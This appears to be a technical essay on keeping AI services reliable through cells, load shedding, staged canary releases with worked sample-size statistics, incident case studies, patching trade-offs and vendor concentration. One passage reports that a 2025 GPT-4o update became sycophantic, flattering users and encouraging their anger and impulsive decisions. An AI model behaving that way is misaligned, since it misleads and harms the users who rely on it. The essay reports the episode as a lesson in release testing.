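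Separate copies can also fail together if the same event triggers the fault in all of them. For example, ten cells might each have their own security certificate, a digital document that proves a server's identity. If an engineer created all ten on the same day with the same lifetime, they will expire together. The operator can prevent this by giving them different expiry dates, just as it can release software to a few cells at a time. It cannot stagger users' questions, so a question that the model gets wrong can still reach every cell at once.

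Failover can carry a fault from one cell to the next. Suppose a customer's prompt crashes every server in cell 1, and the router moves all of that cell's users to cell 2. That customer moves too, and the same prompt crashes cell 2. AWS says it did not design cells as backups for one another, and that one option is to let a failed cell's users wait. An operator that wants failover should first check whether the cause is local, such as a power cut. If it cannot tell, it can move a small group of users and watch the receiving cell before moving the rest.

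### Limiting overload

Even harmless traffic can disable a healthy cell if there is too much of it. Suppose ten cells are each running at 95% of capacity when one fails and its traffic is spread evenly across the other nine. Each now receives about 106% of its capacity. If a second cell fails under the strain, the remaining eight each receive about 119%.

A cell that can answer 100 requests a second and receives 106 falls behind by six every second. After about eight minutes, 3,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes 30 seconds to reach the front. If users' software gives up after 30 seconds, the cell spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for, and retries add to the load. AWS's launch system got into a similar state in October 2025, when leases kept expiring before it could renew them.

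Load shedding avoids this by rejecting some requests immediately. The cell in the example would reject six of every 106 requests and answer the other 100 on time. AWS notes that load shedding is still necessary in the cloud when new machines take a long time to start. New copies of large models are slow to start because they have to load their weights before they can answer requests.

The operator should decide in advance which requests to reject or delay. During the October outage, AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, to save capacity for requests that needed an immediate response. An AI operator could delay overnight document processing before it turns away people in the middle of a conversation.

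Google's *Handling Overload* recommends sending excess requests elsewhere if possible, otherwise giving simpler results, and returning errors only as a last resort. It also warns against measuring capacity in requests per second, because some requests take far more work than others. A language model needs much more computation to summarise a long report than to answer a short question, so a token-based limit that weights input and output tokens differently would probably work better.

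When demand exceeds capacity, an AI service can switch some users to a smaller model that gives simpler results. Suppose demand is 20% above capacity, and the smaller model needs a quarter of the computation for each request. If the operator uses only the main model, it has to reject about 17% of requests. Sending about 22% of requests to the smaller model affects more users, but lets the operator answer everyone. The operator has to load the smaller model in advance, on about 7% of the chips in this example.

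Engineers can find out when a cell needs these measures by sending it test traffic until it starts to fail. AWS considers such overload tests essential. They are more practical with cells than with an undivided service, because engineers have to overload only one cell and can keep real users out of it.

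## Releasing changes in stages

Cells contain a bad change only if the operator does not install it in all of them at once. A staged rollout releases the change to a growing share of the service, with a check before each step. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new programs and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents. Staged rollouts can prevent only some of these. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents. If changes also trigger more than half of Waze's incidents, canary releases would prevent fewer than half of the incidents that changes trigger.

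### From canary to rollback

The operator first installs the change on a few servers, called the canary, and sends them perhaps 1% of requests. The servers still running the old version are the control group. Engineers have to measure the two groups separately. In Google's example, the canary receives 5% of the traffic, and a faulty release makes 20% of those requests fail. The error rate across the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which could pass for ordinary variation.

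Comparing the service before and after a change is less reliable than using a simultaneous control group, because other things change too. If a release goes out on a Monday, a before-and-after comparison may compare a weekend with a working day. A control group removes most of this problem, provided the two groups are alike, which in an AI service requires the same mix of chips, models and prompt lengths. For example, a canary that runs only on GPUs cannot reveal a compiler bug on TPUs.

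The operator then waits, because some faults appear only after hours of use, such as a program slowly filling its memory, and others appear only at busy times. Google recommends running one canary at a time, so that the effects of two changes are not mixed together, and tracking no more than about a dozen measures. An AI operator might track errors, response times, answer lengths, refusals and how often users ask for another answer. Each measure should cover a period no longer than the canary. Otherwise, a 30-minute canary can fail because of errors that happened before it began.

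If the canary does no worse than the control group, the operator extends the change to a larger share. Cloudflare, for instance, releases new programs to its own employees first, then to non-paying customers, and then to growing percentages of the rest. Each team decides in advance which measurements would count as failure, and the release system automatically reverses the change if it detects one. Such a system should also treat missing reports as failures, because a crashed server reports no errors.

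Rollback means returning to the previous version. The operator must have kept that version, and it must be able to read any data the new version has stored. The operator must also stop the bad change from coming back, which OpenAI's deployment system failed to do on 25 July 2026.

### How many requests a canary needs

A fault that visibly spoils 0.8% of requests, for example by returning an error that never otherwise occurs, has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 373 requests. The chance that all 373 are unaffected is 0.992 to the power of 373, or about 5%.

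Many more requests are needed if some already fail for other reasons. Suppose 5% of requests normally fail and the fault raises this to 5.8%. Engineers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of finding a real one (called 80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

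The first bracket reflects the two accepted risks, the second measures the random variation in each group, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates. With rates of 5% and 5.8%, each group needs about 12,500 requests. If the rise is half as large, to 5.4%, each group needs about 48,000.

The control group is usually much larger than the canary, which reduces the number of requests the canary needs. If the control group receives 99 times as many requests, the canary needs only about 6,750. The table shows a possible rollout for a service that receives 100 requests a second.

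| Stage | Share of traffic | Waiting time | Requests to the new version | Requests spoiled by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1% | 1 hour | 3,600 | 29 |
| Second stage | 10% | 4 hours | 144,000 | 1,152 |
| Third stage | 50% | 24 hours | 4.32 million | 34,560 |

If the fault produces an unmistakable error, the canary will probably reveal it in about six minutes. If the fault only raises the failure rate from 5% to 5.8%, the first stage has about an even chance of detecting it, and the second almost certainly will. By the end of the second stage, the fault will have spoiled about 1,200 requests. It would have spoiled 14,400 if the operator had released the change to everyone and noticed the fault after the same five hours.

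A small service has to wait much longer. If it receives one request a second and sends 1% of them to the canary, 373 requests take about ten hours and 12,500 take two weeks. It could use a larger canary, but then a bad change would affect more of its users.

These figures assume that requests are independent, but one user's requests often succeed or fail together. The variance formula for correlated systems also applies here. If each user sends 20 requests with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of requests needed is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, and rises from 12,500 to about 36,000.

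Watching many measures also causes false alarms. With 12 independent measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a harmless release has a 46% chance of failing at least one test. Dividing the 5% risk among the 12 measures brings this back to about 5%, but raises the number of requests needed in each group from 12,500 to about 22,000. Engineers who check the results repeatedly while the requests accumulate need a further correction, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

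### Why declines in quality get through

A server's log doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the operator must rely on indirect signs such as complaints. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of spoiled ones. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers then raises the complaint rate from 1% to only 1.07%, and each group needs about 310,000 requests to show the increase. The 373 requests that are enough to reveal a visible error would almost certainly be too few.

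Copying requests can reduce the number needed to detect a fault. The operator sends the same request to the old and new versions, gives the user only the old version's answer, and grades both. Each request serves as its own control, as in the paired test that Kübler and colleagues recommend. If the fault spoils 0.8% of answers and harmless variation changes the grade of another 1.3%, about 2,600 copied requests are enough.

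The 1.3% comes from repeated runs of a multiple-choice test, and answers in ordinary conversation vary more. Someone must also grade the answers, and every copied request takes extra computation. Google warns that copies can cause side effects in systems that store data. For example, if a request asks an agent to pay an invoice, the operator must prevent the copied request from triggering a second payment.

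In a conversation, a poor answer from the canary becomes part of the next prompt. If the router sends that prompt to the control group, the control's answer may get worse too. The operator should therefore assign each conversation, or preferably each user, to one version.

Better statistics do not help if the operator measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response.

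The update combined several changes, each of which had looked useful alone. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial then relied partly on the same kind of evidence, so including ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A small test aimed at the problem could have done better. For example, engineers could write prompts in which the user states a false belief, then count how often each version agrees. If the old version agrees 10% of the time and the new one 20%, about 200 prompts for each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is hard, though, to know beforehand which behaviour to test. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

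The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

### How different changes travel

An operator may roll out program code carefully but still send other changes to every machine at once. The table shows how each kind of change commonly reaches the machines in an AI service and what its rollout needs.

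| Change | Usual channel | What the first stage needs | What can slow rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Release system | Servers in one cell | New data that the old program cannot read |
| Configuration | Fast system that reaches all machines | Servers in one cell, with a check that the file is valid | Machines that crash before they can fetch the old file |
| Driver or operating system | Vendor's packages, sometimes automatic | Servers of each hardware type | Restarting or reinstalling machines |
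| Compiler | New compiled copies of the model | Every chip type, with typical batch sizes and prompt lengths | Old compiled copies that the operator has deleted |
| Model weights | Large files copied to servers | A small share of users, for long enough to judge quality | Loading the old weights on every server |

Drivers and compilers need both kinds of check. A new driver may stop a server from starting, which is obvious within minutes, but a new compiler may change the model's arithmetic, which takes an equivalence test to detect. Engineers can run that test on the canary servers before sending any users to them. For new weights, the old model's answers are only a partial guide, because the update is meant to change some of those answers.

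Changes to components outside the model also need to be released in stages. Pingoru (2026) reproduces Google's report that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors for nearly two hours. All Gemini models depended on that filter, so an operator that released a new Gemini version in stages would still have had every version behind it.

### Five changes that spread too fast

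In the outages below, most of the companies already released their programs gradually, but the harmful change went through a faster channel.

| Incident | Channel | Missing check | Would different hardware have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Threat-detection data sent to customers' machines | Gradual release, and a test of one data field | Different chips would not, but a different operating system would |
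| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy data copied to every region | Gradual copying, and a switch to enable new code by region | No |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Automatic daily operating-system update | A canary under OpenAI's control | Only with a different operating system or update schedule |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Data file sent to every machine every few minutes | Gradual release, and safe handling of an oversized file | No |
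| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Global configuration system | Gradual release | No, but newer software helped |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two update channels for the company's sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers. One channel carried new versions of the sensor, which went to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. The other channel carried data about new threats, which customers could not delay.

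CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a sensor version released in February 2024, in which one type of detection rule had 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Tests and the first four data updates used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July an update required the sensor to compare that value with something specific. The sensor read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

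CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again, a shortfall within normal weekly variation. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. The fault made machines crash soon after they received the file, so even a small canary would probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike has since added canaries and wider stages with waiting times, and it now lets customers control when they receive the data.

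Google had released the faulty code gradually, but that did not help. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google began adding a feature on 29 May 2025 to Service Control, which checks whether customers' API requests are allowed. The code went out region by region, but no policy used it yet. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed wherever it read the policy.

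Google had built an off switch for the new code, and engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. But in one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their database, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's status system had also failed, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Using both GPUs and TPUs in Google's cloud would have given a customer little protection, because requests to both depended on Service Control.

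In June 2025, an automatic daily update cut OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. OpenAI began reinstalling the servers within two and a half hours, but took more than seven hours to deploy an automated recovery tool and over 15 to restore everything. It then turned off automatic daily updates on these servers so that engineers could control and schedule updates, which means that security fixes now wait until somebody installs them. Servers with AMD GPUs would probably have failed too if they had used the same operating system, network software and update schedule.

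Cloudflare's November outage began with a database change that the company was releasing gradually. The database produced a file for a program that recognises automated traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that updated parts of the database listed some entries twice, which made the file too large for the software that handled requests. Every five minutes, the system generated a new file and sent it to the whole network. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers first suspected an attack, and took about three hours to restore most traffic. The gradual release did not limit the damage, because each file went to the whole network at once, and the intermittent failures made the cause harder to find.

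Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its request-handling software at the time. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave all visitors a score of zero, marking them as bots. This blocked real people on sites that used the scores to keep bots out. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a configuration change in December exposed an error that had been in the old version for years, but that the new version, written in another programming language, did not have it. The December outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Running two versions reduced the damage in both incidents, although the safer version was different each time.

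The December change was part of an urgent response to a security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare released its protection against the flaw gradually. When engineers found that an internal testing tool did not support the protection, they turned the tool off. This step was not urgent, but they made it through the global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds.

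Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) set out a plan to give configuration the same staged releases as code. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have avoided both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of one service, which runs customers' own programs, for different groups of customers. It updates these copies in waves, starting with free customers, who therefore bear more of the risk. It started more than 50 such releases in one week, so staged releases do not have to be rare or slow.

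When no working file is available, Cloudflare decides for each component whether to let traffic through unchecked or to block it. Letting traffic through makes sense for a tool that scores visitors, but it could be dangerous for an AI safety filter. An operator might prefer to return errors until the filter works again.

### Faults that a canary cannot trigger

A canary reveals a fault only if something triggers it during the wait. Google's faulty code ran for two weeks before a policy used it, CrowdStrike's mismatch went untriggered for almost five months, and Cloudflare's December error went untriggered for years. Waiting long enough to catch the last two would not have been practical. The operator can trigger new code in tests, using blank fields and unusual values, and then also release in stages the data or setting that activates it. Google also planned to put every change to critical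 programs behind a feature flag, a switch that engineers can turn on for one region or group of customers at a time.

A canary can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If one request in a million crashes a server, a service with 100 requests a second will have about nine crashes a day, but a canary that handles 3,600 requests has less than a 0.4% chance of receiving such a request. Engineers can test a release by replaying unusual past requests, but this doesn't cover prompts that users haven't written yet.

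A fault that depends on the date affects the canary and the control group at the same moment. For example, a program might calculate "one year from today" by adding one to the year. This works except on 29 February, when it produces a date that does not exist. If the old version has the same error, both groups fail together, so comparing them shows no difference. Running test servers with their clocks set ahead is an easy way to look for such errors.

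Some faults also depend on scale. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes OpenAI's account of a four-hour outage in December 2024 that affected nearly all its services. A new monitoring service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request grows in proportion to the number of machines, a cluster of 5,000 produces 2,500 times the load of one with 100, so a test on a small cluster could look normal. The canary should therefore include a full-sized cluster, and the operator should watch the load on shared systems as well as on the canary's own machines.

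### Separate channels and older versions

An operator can limit the damage from undetected faults by keeping part of its fleet on a separate update channel. Suppose half of the cells receive configuration from one system and half from another, with different credentials and no automatic copying between the two. A bad file in the first system cannot reach the second unless somebody sends it there. The separation is weak if one script updates both systems, or if both fetch the same file from one database, as Cloudflare's machines did in November 2025.

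A second channel gives operators another system to run, secure and test. Settings in the two halves can also diverge until nobody remembers why they differ. In an emergency, engineers have to apply each fix twice and may miss one half. For many operators, it will be cheaper to keep one channel and make it physically unable to update more than a few cells at a time, with a separate, well-guarded route for emergencies.

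Operators can also keep part of the fleet one version behind. If 20% of servers always run the previous release, those servers survive a fault in the new one and give engineers a control group for much longer than an ordinary canary does. But they can carry only 20% of the normal load, plus whatever spare capacity they have. Unless the operator can quickly roll the other servers back, most users will still have to wait.

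Keeping some servers one version behind protects them for about as long as the gap between releases. Google's code was triggered two weeks after its release, so with weekly releases the servers on both versions would have had it by then, while with monthly releases the older ones would not. CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two sensor versions behind, but that helped only if their version predated the February release. It did not delay the data that triggered the crash.

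Holding a release back from a fifth of the servers also leaves any bug it fixes on those servers for longer, and the operator has to check that both versions work with every shared database and service. If the release changes the model weights, those servers need the previous model in memory, and users may notice that two people get different answers to the same question. An operator could reasonably hold weights and drivers back for a few weeks but apply security fixes to both versions straight away.

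### Urgent fixes

Security fixes are an exception to the usual argument for waiting, because each extra hour leaves machines open to attack. This problem became acute in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the bugs were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed them in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks.

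On 21 October at 14:00 UTC, PHP's developers released fixes for flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Amazon report of an attempted attack dated 17 October, four days earlier. Developers had to correct all four supported release series, so a site gained no protection by keeping some servers on an older one. Tsai also quotes a suggestion to block certain file uploads until the update was ready, but a PHP developer warned that only the update would work.

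Some organisations chose a third course and shut systems down. Alion (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* that the Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline until it could patch them safely, and some people briefly could not access parts of Wikipedia. Security agencies in the UK, the EU and the US advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider doing the same. Shutting down avoids both installing an untested update and leaving a server exposed, but it guarantees an outage.

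By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of early successes does not settle this, because the attacks may have been too difficult to cause much harm, or rapid patching may have prevented it. Operators also had to decide how to respond before they knew how difficult the attacks were.

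An operator can roughly calculate how long a staged rollout should delay a patch. Suppose the operator thinks the patch has a 2% chance of breaking its whole service, at a cost of $1 million. A rollout that always caught the problem early would save about $20,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $10 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in each unpatched hour, each hour of delay costs $10,000 on average, so the rollout should add no more than about two hours. If the chance is 1% an hour, the limit falls to about 12 minutes.

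Even 12 minutes leaves time for a short canary. In the service with 100 requests a second, a canary with 10% of the traffic receives 373 requests in under 40 seconds, enough to catch many crashes and obvious errors, but not a slow memory leak or a slight loss of quality. The operator can patch the machines that attackers can reach directly, continue the slower checks afterwards, and keep the old version ready in case the patch causes a worse problem than the flaw.

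Whether to rush a fix depends on more than the severity of the flaw. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published five days after the emergency release, reported another flaw that could also let attackers run their own programs, but no emergency patch was planned for it. For each flaw, an operator has to ask whether attackers already know how to use it, whether they can reach the operator's machines, and whether the vulnerable part can be closed off in the meantime. An AI company might rush a driver fix to servers that run customers' own programs, but give the same fix a normal rollout on servers that run only the company's programs.

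## Choosing a mix and testing it

Few operators can afford every defence, so they need a way to compare them. One simple measure of a failure's impact is the share of the service it affects multiplied by its length in minutes. A failure that stops the whole service for 30 minutes scores 30, and one that stops a tenth of it for the same time scores 3.

### One service, four designs

Suppose engineers take 30 minutes to stop any failure and cannot move users elsewhere in the meantime. The operator can run one platform or split its traffic equally between two from different vendors. With either setup, it can send each change everywhere at once or try it on a 10% canary first.

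| Failure | One platform, no canary | Two platforms, no canary | One platform, canary | Two platforms, canary on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A release that breaks every platform | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| A release that triggers a compiler bug on one platform | 30 | 15 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A dormant flaw that stops every chip of one kind at once | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| A wrong answer that the model has learned | Baseline | No help | No help | No help |

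The canary limits the damage from a bad release whether or not the fault is specific to one platform. It does not help with the dormant chip flaw (a date error in the firmware, for example), because no release triggers it. Dividing the service into cells does not help either, since every cell has the same chips. With chips from two vendors, half the service keeps running. Neither hardware diversity nor segmentation affects the wrong answer.

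The table overstates the benefit of a second platform because it leaves out that platform's own faults. Suppose that in a typical year ten releases would break every platform, each platform has two compiler bugs, and each kind of chip has a dormant flaw that strikes once in five years. The next table adds up the expected losses. Its last row assumes that either platform can carry the whole load and that the operator needs two minutes to move users off a faulty one.

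| Design | Releases that break everything | Compiler bugs | Chip flaws | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, no canary | 300 | 60 | 6 | 366 |
| Two platforms, no canary | 300 | 60 | 6 | 366 |
| One platform, canary | 30 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Two platforms, canary on both | 30 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| Two platforms, canary on both, full failover | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 31 |

Without failover, the second platform makes failures smaller but more frequent, so the total stays the same. With failover, the total falls only from 42 to 31, and the operator has to pay for twice the capacity it normally needs.

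Longer failures change this result. If the chip flaw takes a day to fix instead of 30 minutes, a service with one platform loses 1,440 minutes once in five years, or an average of 288 minutes a year. The yearly total for one platform with a canary rises from 42 minutes to 324, while the total for two platforms with full failover stays at 31. A second vendor is therefore most useful against rare failures that the operator cannot quickly fix or reverse.

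Losing a vendor altogether is one such failure. *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, a TechRadar opinion article by Ben Lipczynski of the technology company Origina, describes a 2026 case in which an outside decision connected with export controls cut organisations off from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, seemingly overnight. No canary or cell would have helped those customers, but another vendor's model might have. A single government decision could still cut customers off from two vendors if both are subject to that government.

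### Slower detection and smaller faults

The canary figures depend on engineers noticing the fault within 30 minutes, but they may take longer with a smaller canary. If they need to see a certain number of spoiled requests to be sure, a 1% canary takes ten times as long as a 10% canary to produce them. The fault then lasts 300 minutes instead of 30, and the loss is 3 in both cases. A smaller canary reduces only the loss from delays that don't depend on the number of requests, such as the ten minutes an engineer takes to answer an alarm.

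A canary can also slightly increase the loss from a fault. Suppose nobody notices the fault during an hour on the canary, and the operator then sends the release to everyone and takes 30 minutes to stop it. The loss is 6 on the canary and 30 afterwards, or 36 in total, compared with 30 without a canary. But the canary still reduces the average loss if it catches more than about 18% of such faults.

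Small faults that last for weeks can cause a larger loss than any of the outages in the example. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If the share stayed at that level for the 24 days until the load-balancing change, the loss was equivalent to stopping the model completely for about 276 minutes. The measure gives poor and missing answers the same weight, although they are rarely equally bad.

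### What the defences cost

Companies publish few figures for these costs, but the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale gives some indication of the engineering work. It describes software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips and took "years of significant investment to build", according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Forlini gives no amount for that investment.

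The cost of the chips is clearer. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. An estimated third or less of that went on serving customers, which is at most about $3 billion, or $16 million a day. If a company needed 30 engineers at $500,000 a year each to maintain a second platform, they would cost $15 million a year, about as much as one day of serving at that scale.

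For a company of Anthropic's size, spare capacity costs much more than the engineers. Ten equal cells need about 11% extra capacity to survive the loss of one, which would cost up to $330 million every six months. A second platform that could carry the whole load would cost up to $3 billion over the same period. For a small operator that spends $5 million a year on chips, the same 30 engineers would cost three times as much as a complete second set of chips. A firm that only buys access to models can avoid most of both costs.

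Most of Anthropic's computing went to research and development, so a company like it might use research chips as a reserve if it could free them quickly and they were not in the building that failed.

Growth in customer traffic can use up a reserve within months. Forlini puts Anthropic's computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. If Downing's total covers the same costs, they were $3.3 billion in the first quarter and rose by about 70% in three months. An operator whose traffic grew that fast could fail a failover test in April that it had passed in January.

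Using several kinds of chip can raise or lower efficiency. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own for running models. In a public benchmark, it produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with, which Friar attributes to designing the model, software, chip, memory and network together. Software tuned so closely to one chip may run less well on others, so a company that wants every model to run on every chip may have to give up some of this gain. Making the outputs agree more closely also slows the model. With the faster of the methods that Fuadi and colleagues tested, the model took 1.3 times as long.

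Staged releases delay good changes as well as bad ones. In a rollout that reaches 1% of users for an hour, 10% for four hours and 50% for a day, the average user waits about 17 hours. If the change fixes a fault that spoils 0.8% of answers, the wait spoils as many answers as about 8 minutes of full outage. The rollout prevents up to 30 minutes of outage if the change would have broken the whole service, so staging this fix is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is above about one in four. Going straight from 10% to everyone reduces the loss from waiting to about 2 minutes and the break-even chance to about 7%, but leaves less time to notice a fault that appears slowly.

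Finally, every extra supplier adds a commercial risk as well as another target for attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. Forlini quotes a warning in the prospectus that they could "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and might put their own computing needs first.

### Why AI companies buy several kinds of chip

AI companies have other reasons to mix hardware despite these drawbacks, and the most pressing is supply. When OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips in October 2025, it also planned to buy more from Nvidia, because it needed more chips than it could get from one company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal was "all incremental to our work with Nvidia" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would buy several gigawatts of Google TPU capacity, starting in 2027, after its annualised revenue had risen from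 about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion.

Price and bargaining power also matter. Friar writes that keeping "credible choice across providers, hardware, and deployment models" lets OpenAI send work where it gets the best performance for the money and "maintain pricing discipline". Jalapeño strengthens OpenAI's position because a supplier that raises its prices could lose work to the company's own chip. According to Forlini, Anthropic's software for assigning work to different chips keeps costs down and reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier.

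Both companies also mention resilience. Anthropic said in April that its variety of chips gave "greater resilience for customers who depend on Claude for critical work". In January, OpenAI (2026) announced a deal for 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, which makes very large chips for fast answers. It described its strategy as building "a resilient portfolio that matches the right systems to the right workloads".

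However, matching chips to workloads can conflict with using them as backups. If a voice assistant runs only on Cerebras chips and long research tasks run only on Nvidia's, neither service can fall back on the other's chips. A company that buys several kinds because it is short of capacity will probably keep all of them busy and, like the operator with two platforms and no failover, have no backup. None of the three 2026 statements covers how much traffic could move from one kind of chip to another, or how quickly. A long list of suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a service could survive losing one.

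### The Microsoft outage and the argument over concentration

Engineers and campaigners disagree about which defence deserves the most effort, and an outage at Microsoft in November 2026 helps in comparing their views. Microsoft 365, which includes email, Teams meetings and the AI assistant Copilot, was disrupted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. If a quarter of the service was down on average, the loss was equivalent to about 360 minutes of full outage, as much as 12 bad releases that each took down the whole service for 30 minutes.

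Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. The defect was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers would normally have coped, but some became unresponsive. The service automatically redistributed their traffic, which probably increased the load on the servers that still worked. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, cites a Microsoft executive's explanation that the defect involved "lock contention", in which tasks wait for one another to use a shared resource.

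Engineers who put release discipline first can point to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), which reports that a July update introduced the defect. It also reports that the maintenance removed 14% of the gateways' capacity and that more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. An ordinary canary in July would probably have missed the defect, which appeared only under heavy load, but one under artificial load might have found it. Wider evidence also supports their view. Changes trigger most of Google's incidents, and different chips would not have stopped any of the five fast-spreading changes in 2024 and 2025.

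Cells were not enough, though. Microsoft had designed its infrastructure with separate gateways and geographical divisions, as Komaitis (2026) notes in *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*. People who favour technical diversity, as Geer and colleagues did in 2003, could reply that these divisions all contained the same defect. Different processors would probably not have removed it, but running some gateways on another operating system might have. Even another configuration of Windows could have helped, because Microsoft found the defect only in a configuration that its email service used. This would have been much cheaper than a second vendor, although the other configuration might have had its own defects.

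Campaigners against market concentration start from the number of people who depend on one company. Mir (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues in *Outage Chaos* for stronger antitrust law and for making competing products work together (interoperability). EFF's *Tech Monopolies Make Outages Worse* (2026) adds that when everything relies on "a few digital monocultures", one mistake can have a very large effect. Doctorow (2026), in *I told you so*, calls Microsoft "too big to live" and says antitrust rules made an illegal monopoly almost impossible to prove, so governments rarely challenged one.

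Multiplying the share of users affected by the minutes of downtime misses part of their argument, which is that harm can grow faster than the share of users affected. Passengers can book with another airline when one airline's systems fail, but not when every airline's do. Suppose one company serves everyone and is down for one hour a year, while ten less reliable companies would each serve a tenth of users and each be down for five hours a year, all at different times. Share times minutes gives 60 for the single company and a total of 300 for the ten. If harm grows with the square of the share, the totals are 60 and 30. Whether concentration is worse therefore depends on how much more reliable the large company is and how fast harm grows as more users lose service together.

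Squaring also makes technical diversity look better in the worked example. A flaw in one chip line counts as 30 when it stops the whole service and 7.5 when it stops half, so two such flaws on a divided fleet count as 15. An operator that serves hospitals or power companies might reasonably use such a measure, but one that serves gamers might not.

Having more companies does not guarantee that their services will fail independently. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT belong to three competitors, yet all three had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026, and two of them probably shared a failed site. If ten new cloud companies all rented space in the same data centres, users would get ten less reliable services that still failed together. Breaking up a large company also takes years, whereas an operator can start rolling out configuration changes in stages within weeks. But a single operator has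 little power over the market, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a choice that is sensible for each firm can leave all of them worse off.

The EU has begun to act on competition among cloud providers. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened investigations in November 2025 and decided on 8 December 2026 that AWS and Azure were "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026) says the two companies have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services on their clouds, and could be fined up to 10% of global turnover.

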